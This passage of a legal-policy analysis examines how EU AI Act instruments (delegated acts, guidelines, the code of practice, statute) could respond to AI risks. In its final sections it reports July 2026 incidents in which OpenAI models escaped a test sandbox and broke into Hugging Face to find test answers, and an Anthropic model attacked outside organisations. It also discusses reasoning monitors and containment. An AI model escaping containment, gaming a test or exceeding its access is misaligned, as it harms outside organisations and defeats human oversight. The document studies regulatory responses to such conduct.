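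The Commission's power to change the compute threshold by delegated act has limits. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 floating-point operations would in effect merge the two tiers of general-purpose AI models, and raising it to 10^30 would mean that the presumption of systemic risk applied to no model. Although either change would alter only a number, it would undo the legislature's basic choice to regulate the two tiers differently, and a court could well annul it.

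### The list of systemic risks

In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen about the third draft of the code of practice. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the Council. They objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and cited *Parliament v Council* for the principle that only the legislature can settle such a question.

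A model can enter the stricter tier through its capabilities or its reach. Once it is in the tier, they wrote, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, and the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. They thought the drafters had confused the test for entering the tier with the risks a provider must then assess. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

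The definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, a condition that weakens the letter's case and that the letter omits. The drafters could reasonably ask whether a risk that much weaker models also pose meets that condition. But the signatories are right that a model's reach matters. Suppose the Commission puts a moderately capable model in the tier because half of Europe's employers use it to compare job applicants. Discrimination would then be one of the main reasons to worry about the model, yet the provider could leave that risk out by arguing that it is not specific to advanced capabilities.

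The standard reply is that the code is voluntary and the statute still governs. Article 55 covers every systemic risk in the Act's definition, whether or not the code lists it, so a company could follow the code's list and still break the law by ignoring a foreseeable threat to elections. In addition, the essential-elements rule limits the powers that a law gives the Commission, and the thirteen experts could not bind anyone.

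The reply is probably right in law, but it is less reassuring in practice because the Commission has said that it checks signatories mainly against the code. If a risk is missing from the list, the AI Office may never ask about it, and would have trouble justifying a fine after endorsing the code. The final text requires companies to look for other risks, but this helps only partly because the company makes the first judgement.

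According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Brando Benifei, who had signed the letter, and Michael McNamara, his co-chair on Parliament's AI working group, welcomed the code as a compromise and a first layer of protection. Both worried about how it would be implemented. National parliaments had no more power over the text than the European Parliament did. The French Senate's European affairs committee adopted a political opinion in May 2025, *Avis politique relatif au code de bonnes pratiques en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2025), but the Commission was free to disregard it.

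### Challenging binding acts

Under Article 263 TFEU, the EU courts can annul a delegated or implementing act if the Commission lacked the power to adopt it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the treaties or other EU law, or misused its powers. Claimants have about two months from publication to sue. The Parliament, the Council and the member states can always bring a case, but a company or organisation normally has to show that the act directly affects its legal position.

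That condition favours challenges from companies. If the Commission lowered the threshold, a developer newly presumed to belong in the stricter tier would have a good chance of being heard. If the Commission raised it, a campaign group that thought the change dangerous probably would not be heard, because its own rights and duties would stay the same. The group would have to persuade the Parliament or a government to sue. The courts are therefore better placed to correct rules that are too strict than rules that are too lax.

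A company that misses the two-month deadline can still challenge the act indirectly. If the Commission fines it for breaching a systemic-risk duty, the company can contest the fine and argue that the threshold it is based on is unlawful. The judges can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Challenging guidelines

EU courts usually do not review guidelines directly. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P), Belgium challenged a 2014 Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online. It argued that the Commission was using a non-binding text to regulate a field in which the EU had not harmonised national laws. In 2018 the Court refused to hear the case on its merits. Recommendations are not binding under the treaties, and the Court saw them as a way for EU institutions to "exhort and to persuade". It would make an exception only for a text that was a recommendation in name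 alone.

Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court on the case, had recommended a broader test. He argued that governments and companies often follow soft law because they expect consequences if they don't, and that an institution can exceed its powers by persuasion as well as by command. His argument applies well to the AI guidelines, since a company that ignores the one-third rule for modified models risks a fine from the Commission, which wrote the rule. But if every guideline could be annulled, the Commission would have a reason to publish fewer of them, and companies would know less about its plans.

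EU guidelines can be challenged indirectly through national courts. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor products for ordinary customers. When the French banking supervisor announced that it would follow them, the French banking federation challenged the announcement before France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. In *FBF* (C-911/19), decided in 2021, the Court of Justice confirmed that nobody could seek annulment of the guidelines directly, but it examined their validity because a national court had asked it to. It checked closely whether the agency had stayed within its powers and concluded that it had.

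This route should work reasonably well for the guidelines on high-risk systems, because national authorities will apply them and companies can challenge those authorities' decisions in national courts. It is much less useful for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and there is normally no national decision to challenge. A company that disagrees with the one-third rule would have to wait for the Commission to act against it, or hope that the question came up in a private lawsuit.

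If the Commission did act, the company could challenge its decision, and the judges would interpret the Act for themselves. The Court also let the companies in *Dansk Rørindustri* contest the Commission's fining guidelines as part of their case against the fines. But a company has to risk a fine to bring such a challenge, so a mistaken guideline could shape behaviour for years before any court reviewed it.

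### Could the code count as EU law?

A voluntary text can be part of EU law. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone used under a Dublin youth centre, where the floors and ceilings later cracked. The dispute involved a harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret one. The Court held in 2016 that it could, because the Commission had requested the privately written standard, supervised the work and published its reference in the Official Journal, and products that met the standard gained a presumption of conformity.

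Two non-profit organisations wanted free access to toy safety standards that the standards bodies sold. In 2024 the Court held in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people need to be able to read the law.

The code of practice resembles a standard in that the AI Act provides for it, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission assessed the result. In the Verfassungsblog article on the third draft, Ebers had little doubt that the Court would recognise the code as part of EU law, but assumed that the Commission would approve it by implementing act and that following it would create a presumption of conformity. Neither happened, and the Omnibus has since made both impossible. The code therefore lacks the two features that did most to give the standard in *James Elliott* legal effect, and a court might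 or might not recognise it as part of EU law.

Some people already treat the code of practice much like law. The study of Commitment 8 that the European Commission published in October 2026 interpreted the text in light of general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it achieves its purpose).

The code is free online, so nobody needs a court order to read it. If the code were recognised as part of EU law, national courts could ask the Court of Justice to interpret its vague terms, such as "appropriate" safeguards. The AI Office currently gives the most authoritative interpretation, in a taskforce whose meetings are closed to the public.

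Recognition could also strengthen Ebers' objection that the drafters went beyond the Act. Ebers noted that an implementing act may not supplement a law, even in its non-essential elements. If the Commission wrote binding common rules under Article 56(9), it would have to leave out any duty without a basis in the Act. A voluntary code can contain such duties because companies consent to them, but this defence weakens the more the code works like law.

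### The dispute over energy data

The clearest alleged conflict between the code and the Act concerns the reporting of energy use. Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act require a provider to document its model's energy consumption. A provider that does not know the figure can base it on the computational resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The code's documentation form also asks for energy consumption, but according to the Green Software Foundation, a provider can claim an exemption if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider".

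A rough estimate needs little information. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts and performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% of its peak, or 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that gives

energy = 10^25 ÷ (5.7 × 10^11) ≈ 1.75 × 10^13 joules ≈ 4.9 gigawatt-hours.

Cooling and the rest of the servers might bring the total to between 7 and 10 gigawatt-hours. The range is wide, but a provider that knows which chips it rented and how much computation it used can calculate it without the data centre's help. The exemption therefore seems rarely, if ever, necessary for training. Energy use after release is harder to estimate, especially when other companies run the model.

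The Commission had found energy consumption a difficult subject from the start. Irina Orssich, its head of sector for AI policy, said in November 2024 that it had come up in the negotiations on the Act but that "it was hardly possible to measure it", Euronews reported. Officials were looking for benchmarks.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act and signed the March letter, objected to the exemption soon after the code came out. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 29 July that Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to fix the problem in its adequacy assessment. The Commission endorsed the code a few days later with the exemption still in it.

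Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violated the binding text of the Act and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the code by implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU.

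Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to address the energy complaint, clarify why it thought it could not assess individual elements of the code, and explain how it would decide whether to give the code general validity. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

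The Commission's position has some merit. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies agreed to a particular text. If officials could rewrite single clauses afterwards, the experts' independence would mean little and companies would not know what they had signed. But the Commission could have endorsed the code without rewriting it, while stating publicly that the exemption does not release anyone from Annex XI and that it expects an estimate based on computation. If the Commission can judge only the code as a whole, an unlawful clause can survive because the rest of the text is useful.

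A delegated act would have been a better way to deal with the measurement problem. Article 53(5) lets the Commission specify how providers measure and calculate what they document, and the Parliament or the Council could have vetoed the result. Instead, in its priorities for 2026, the Commission postponed a method for estimating energy consumption. But that spring it opened a consultation, which ran until 15 May, for a study on AI's energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The study is meant to inform a measurement framework and a possible energy label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

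Anjinho closed the inquiry in October, after 231 days. She encouraged the Commission to act, but the Commission does not have to follow this encouragement, which was announced in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). By then the legislators had removed the power to grant general validity, so that part of the dispute no longer mattered in practice. The code had also been in use for well over a year with the exemption unchanged.

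The complaint at least let the Ombudsman make the Commission explain itself, which a lawsuit probably could not have done. An individual member of Parliament has no special right to sue over EU acts, and neither the code nor the Commission's endorsement looks like a binding act that a court could annul.

### What a panel of experts preferred

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of which instruments European specialists would choose. It reports a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements about policy as well as consensus. Of the 203 experts invited in spring 2024, 22 answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Twelve of them answered both, so 29 people took part in all. The second round included seven people from think tanks and non-profits, six academics, five policymakers and only one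 person from industry.

In the second questionnaire, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important various factors were for keeping the EU's AI rules up to date.

| Factor | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 4.44 |
| Updates through delegated and implementing acts | 3.94 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 3.61 |
| A risk-based approach | 3.61 |
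| Standardisation with industry | 3.56 |
| Regulatory sandboxes and test-beds | 3.39 |

Panel members also rated how far they agreed that the EU should keep relying on "industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Their agreement averaged 1.95 out of 5, and 80% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have leaned towards formal regulation because it had so few industry respondents. Even quite a large correction for this would not reverse the panel's rejection of self-regulation, since it would take about ten more respondents, all strongly in favour, to bring the average up to neutral. The order of the factors in the table is much less certain, because with 18 answers a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

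The survey's wording is a bigger problem than the size of its panel. The item on self-regulation grouped codes with standards and conformity assessments, under a label that many people dislike. The same panel rated standardisation with industry as fairly important, so some members were probably rejecting the label. They also answered before anyone had drafted the code, and "industry self-regulation" is a poor description of a text that independent experts wrote. The survey is stronger evidence for binding updates than against this particular code.

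The high rating for resources fits what has happened since. One respondent was encouraged by the instruments for changing the Act but added that such updates had been slow in the past. The panel also wanted more citizen participation, for example through citizens' panels, but thought it unlikely. It rated new forms of participation 4.14 for desirability and 2.82 for probability.

### Authorisation, openness and review

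| Instrument | Basis for its content | What outsiders can see and influence | How it can reach a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | A specific power, limited to non-essential elements | The Commission normally publishes the draft for four weeks | Direct action for annulment, or a challenge to a later decision |
| Implementing act | A power to apply the Act, without adding to it | Normally the same; the committee meets in private | The same as for a delegated act |
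| Harmonised standard | A request from the Commission | Mainly members of the standards bodies take part in drafting | The Court can interpret it |
| Guidelines | The Commission's own reading of the Act | A public consultation is usual but not required | Through a decision or a national case |
| Code of practice | Article 56, and the consent of those who sign | The three drafts were public, but the last stage was not | Only indirectly, and its legal status is uncertain |

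Delegated acts do best on authorisation and review, and the veto gives the Parliament more control over them than over anything else in the table. The code did better than most on openness until March 2025. A company can choose not to follow the code, but that choice doesn't protect other people, such as a job applicant rejected by an AI system, who never agreed to leave discrimination to the provider's judgement.

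Harmonised standards have a firmer legal status than the code but are harder for outsiders to follow while they are being written. European Ombudsman Anjinho investigated how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in developing AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She announced on 27 November that she had asked the Commission to act on the standards bodies' openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Statutes can also fall short on procedure. Anjinho examined complaints about laws that the Commission had fast-tracked as urgent in 2025, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI without an impact assessment.

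### Can an outdated rule be legitimate?

A rule can also lose legitimacy by staying the same. The Parliament and the Council chose the threshold of 10^25 operations only to identify unusually capable models. If it no longer identifies them, leaving it unchanged departs from their decision, and companies bear or escape duties for reasons that elected politicians would no longer defend.

The treaties offer a remedy for this kind of inaction. Under Article 265 TFEU, the Parliament, the Council or a member state can call on the Commission to act, and can go to court if it has not taken a position within two months. Sweden won such a case in 2015. A law on biocides, a group of pesticides and disinfectants, had required the Commission to adopt a delegated act by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and said it first needed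 an impact assessment. The General Court rejected this argument in *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), but the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017.

A similar case about the computing threshold would be harder to win, because Article 51(3) has no deadline and the word "necessary" leaves the Commission room for judgement. The Commission could answer that it had looked at the evidence and saw no need for a change yet. Even that would be an improvement, because it would have to give a reason that others could dispute.

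The argument that a rule is outdated needs limits, because otherwise officials could use it to rewrite any rule. It is convincing for the threshold because the legislators named the number, gave a reason for changing it and kept a veto. It does not justify narrowing the risks that a provider must assess, because the legislators never asked anyone to do that.

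## Which instruments could respond to the July 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026), which disclosed their involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose models were responsible.

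The known damage was limited. The models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its Claude models had attacked three outside organisations during testing.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. If so, a rule that takes two years to write may come too late.

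### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

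In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concluded that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. On this reading, only providers of models already on the market have to report serious incidents. The exemption for models not yet on the market does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape probably doesn't count.

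Some officials and lawyers read the Act more broadly. According to Stanciuc, sources familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. OpenAI could reply that Article 2(8) exempts work before release from the whole Act, including Article 55. "Development" would then refer only to risks that begin in the laboratory and matter once the model is on sale.

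The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved alongside the unreleased model that Küsters described. OpenAI's later account shows that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Digital SME, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider has duties to secure it and report serious incidents.

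OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to DW, the same month as the break-in. If the tests came before the launch, OpenAI could still rely on the exemption. A case about GPT-5.6 Sol would also leave out most of what happened, because the unreleased model did most of the damage.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider that trains its own model further does not create a new model. If OpenAI built the internal prototype from the same base as a product it already sold in the EU, the Commission could treat the prototype and the product as one model that was already on the market. OpenAI has said the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't settle whether they share a base.

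Euractiv also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. The notification makes it slightly harder for OpenAI to argue that the Act is irrelevant to the case, but it does not prove a legal duty to report, because a company may report an incident as a precaution.

### Enforcing the Act as it stands

Enforcement was the only response available within weeks. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to impose fines, demand information and access to models, and order a provider to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The procedure for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

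These powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The duties had already applied for almost a year, as Tech Policy Press notes, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct that predates the power to fine. The Commission could avoid this dispute by looking at OpenAI's conduct from August onwards, for example whether it reassessed its risks.

On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how easily people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission's first information requests covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission's further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November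 also covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

If a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply. In their open letter, The Future Society and two other organisations asked EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to taking models off the market. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the letter.

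That power is of little use against the prototype, which was never on the market and has already been deactivated by OpenAI. The Commission would have to pressure OpenAI through the products the company sells. It could, for instance, require better containment during tests as a condition for keeping a related model on sale, but only if it could show that that model itself posed a systemic risk.

A decision against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, although other developers would read it closely. If the company challenged it, EU judges would have to decide how far the exemption goes. Their ruling would apply to everyone, but it would probably take years.

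### Explaining the exemption in guidelines

The Commission could issue new guidelines explaining to every developer how it interprets Article 2(8). They could state, for example, that the duties attached to a model already on the market still apply when its provider tests it internally, and that an attack on an outside organisation is not part of a test, even if it begins as one. A court might disagree on the second point, because the models broke into Hugging Face to pass the test.

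Küsters asks the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that arise from testing before release. They could do so in the code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a dedicated mechanism. Guidance would also cover companies that refused to sign the code, such as Meta.

Guidelines would help most in borderline cases like that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company trained a completely new model, never sold any version of it, and let it escape during a test, the Commission could ask the company to report the escape. It could not use guidelines to require this, because they only explain what is already in the Act.

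### Revising the safety chapter of the code

A revised code could go beyond what the Act requires, because companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic could commit to isolating dangerous tests, monitoring them and reporting any escape to the AI Office, whether or not they plan to sell the model.

OpenAI's account of the incident suggests that such commitments could help. The company had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. An internal team had also noticed signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what those signs meant. A code could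 therefore usefully specify who must be told about such signs and who can stop a test.

OpenAI has since made some of these changes itself. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In the most serious cases, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The drafters of a new code could use these rules as a starting point for other companies, though OpenAI could relax its own rules before the code is finished.

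*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the taskforce meeting on 17 July, the AI Office also explained how companies can analyse the use of their models as part of monitoring after release. The meeting took place the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. The advice concerns models on the market, so it would not have covered OpenAI's prototype. The Office could discuss internal tests at a later meeting, but it could not add a new duty that way.

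Breaking the code does not in itself lead to a fine. So if the Act did not cover unreleased models, a promise about them in a revised code would have little legal force.

### Delegated acts and common rules

A delegated act could do little about these incidents. The Commission could lower the computing threshold or change the criteria for the systemic-risk tier, but OpenAI already has duties in that tier, and neither change would affect the exemption for testing. The most relevant power is over technical documentation, which the Commission could use to require providers to record how they isolate and monitor models during tests. Those records would give the AI Office better evidence about models on the market, but the requirement would not oblige anyone to contain a prototype.

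Common rules adopted by implementing act would also bind companies that did not sign the code. The AI Office could justify them by pointing to the code's lack of clear commitments on prototypes that will never go on sale. But if Article 55 does not apply to a prototype, rules on how to carry out that article do not apply to it either.

### Why the exemption itself needs a new statute

The Commission has no power to amend the research exemption in Article 2(8). The legislators let it adjust a different part of Article 2, on overlapping product-safety rules. Even if they had tried to delegate the power to amend the exemption, the essential-elements rule would probably have prevented it, because the exemption determines which activities the Act regulates and narrowing it would mean weighing scientific freedom against public safety.

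The legislators could still leave some details to the Commission. For example, they could require in the Act that companies report when a model escapes from a test and affects outsiders, and let the Commission decide by delegated act what the report must contain.

There are good reasons to keep most of the exemption. OpenAI ran the test to learn how dangerous its models were and which safeguards they needed. If every internal test brought full legal duties, some companies might test less or search less thoroughly for dangerous abilities. A narrower amendment could keep ordinary research exempt and require only that companies contain their most capable models and report escapes. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

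An amendment would also need a link between the developer and the EU. OpenAI sells models there, so legislators could attach a reporting duty to its presence on the market. Covering a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in Europe would be much harder, even if one of its models attacked a European company.

The text of the Digital Omnibus on AI was final before OpenAI's disclosure, so it could not address the incidents. It kept the existing duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out, and the testing exemption.

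### What held the response back

The table shows estimates of when each instrument could have been ready, based on the durations given earlier. Except for enforcement, the dates assume that a draft exists on the starting day, which for the code is the day of a new kick-off meeting.

| Instrument | What it could change for tests like OpenAI's | Whom it would cover | Start on 21 July 2026 | Start on 5 December 2026 |
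|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | One company's conduct, if the Act applies | The company under investigation | From 2 August 2026 | Already available |
| Common rules | How providers carry out existing duties | All providers with duties under the Act | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Guidelines | The Commission's view of where the exemption ends | All developers, though without binding them | October 2026 | March 2027 |
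| Delegated act | What providers document | All providers with duties under the Act | December 2026 | May 2027 |
| Statute | The exemption itself | Whoever the legislators choose | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| Revised code | Containment, monitoring and reporting | Companies that sign | April 2027 | September 2027 |

Procedure was not the main obstacle, because the Commission had time to issue guidelines on the exemption by 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The guidelines on general-purpose models took 87 days from draft to approval, which would have left 50 days to write the draft. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft, started revising the code or proposed an amendment.

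A shortage of staff probably slowed the investigation. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen wrote in reply to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These staff have to follow every advanced model on the EU market, not only OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

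But the Commission had plenty of evidence about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one on the models' behaviour. The Commission can also appoint outside experts for its evaluations. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would normally take days. It had to use an open-weight model because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the material. With such help, 40 people can investigate a single break-in, but not a long series of them.

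The Act's unclear scope constrained the Commission more than staffing or procedure did. If the Act had plainly covered internal tests, OpenAI would have had a clear duty to report the escape, and the Commission could have opened formal proceedings in August without first working out whether it had a case. More staff or a shorter procedure would not have settled whether the Act applied. The Commission could still ask questions, but every later step was riskier because a court could decide that it did not.

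The scope has stayed unclear largely for political reasons. In late September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had still not decided whether to tighten regulation, partly because doing so might weaken the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) takes this from a *New York Times* article based on more than 20 interviews, which said the breach fell into a "murky area". Virkkunen put much of the emphasis on an international agreement. The EU backed an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and raised the subject in the G7.

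Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's political family, said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing developments and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. He also complained that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI. Other members proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act. Depending on how legislators wrote them, such provisions could help a company like Hugging Face claim compensation even when the attack came from an unreleased model. The AI Office would not learn of an escape through them, though the prospect of paying damages might make developers more careful.

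The formal investigations expected in December or January may show that the existing text is enough, which is a reason to wait. Rewriting the exemption would make little sense if the judges were likely to accept the wider reading. But the Commission could have published its interpretation while it investigated, so that developers would have known what to report if another model escaped in the meantime.

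Legal scope was therefore the main limit on the response to this incident, and the same gap remains open for the next one mainly because no political decision was made. This ranking comes from one unusual case, in which the enforcement powers were only days away and both companies disclosed what had happened. If a company kept an escape secret, the main question would be whether the AI Office could find out about it. If a customer's agent, running on a released model, had broken into Hugging Face in September, the testing exemption would not have mattered, and the response would have depended much more on how quickly those 40 people could work.
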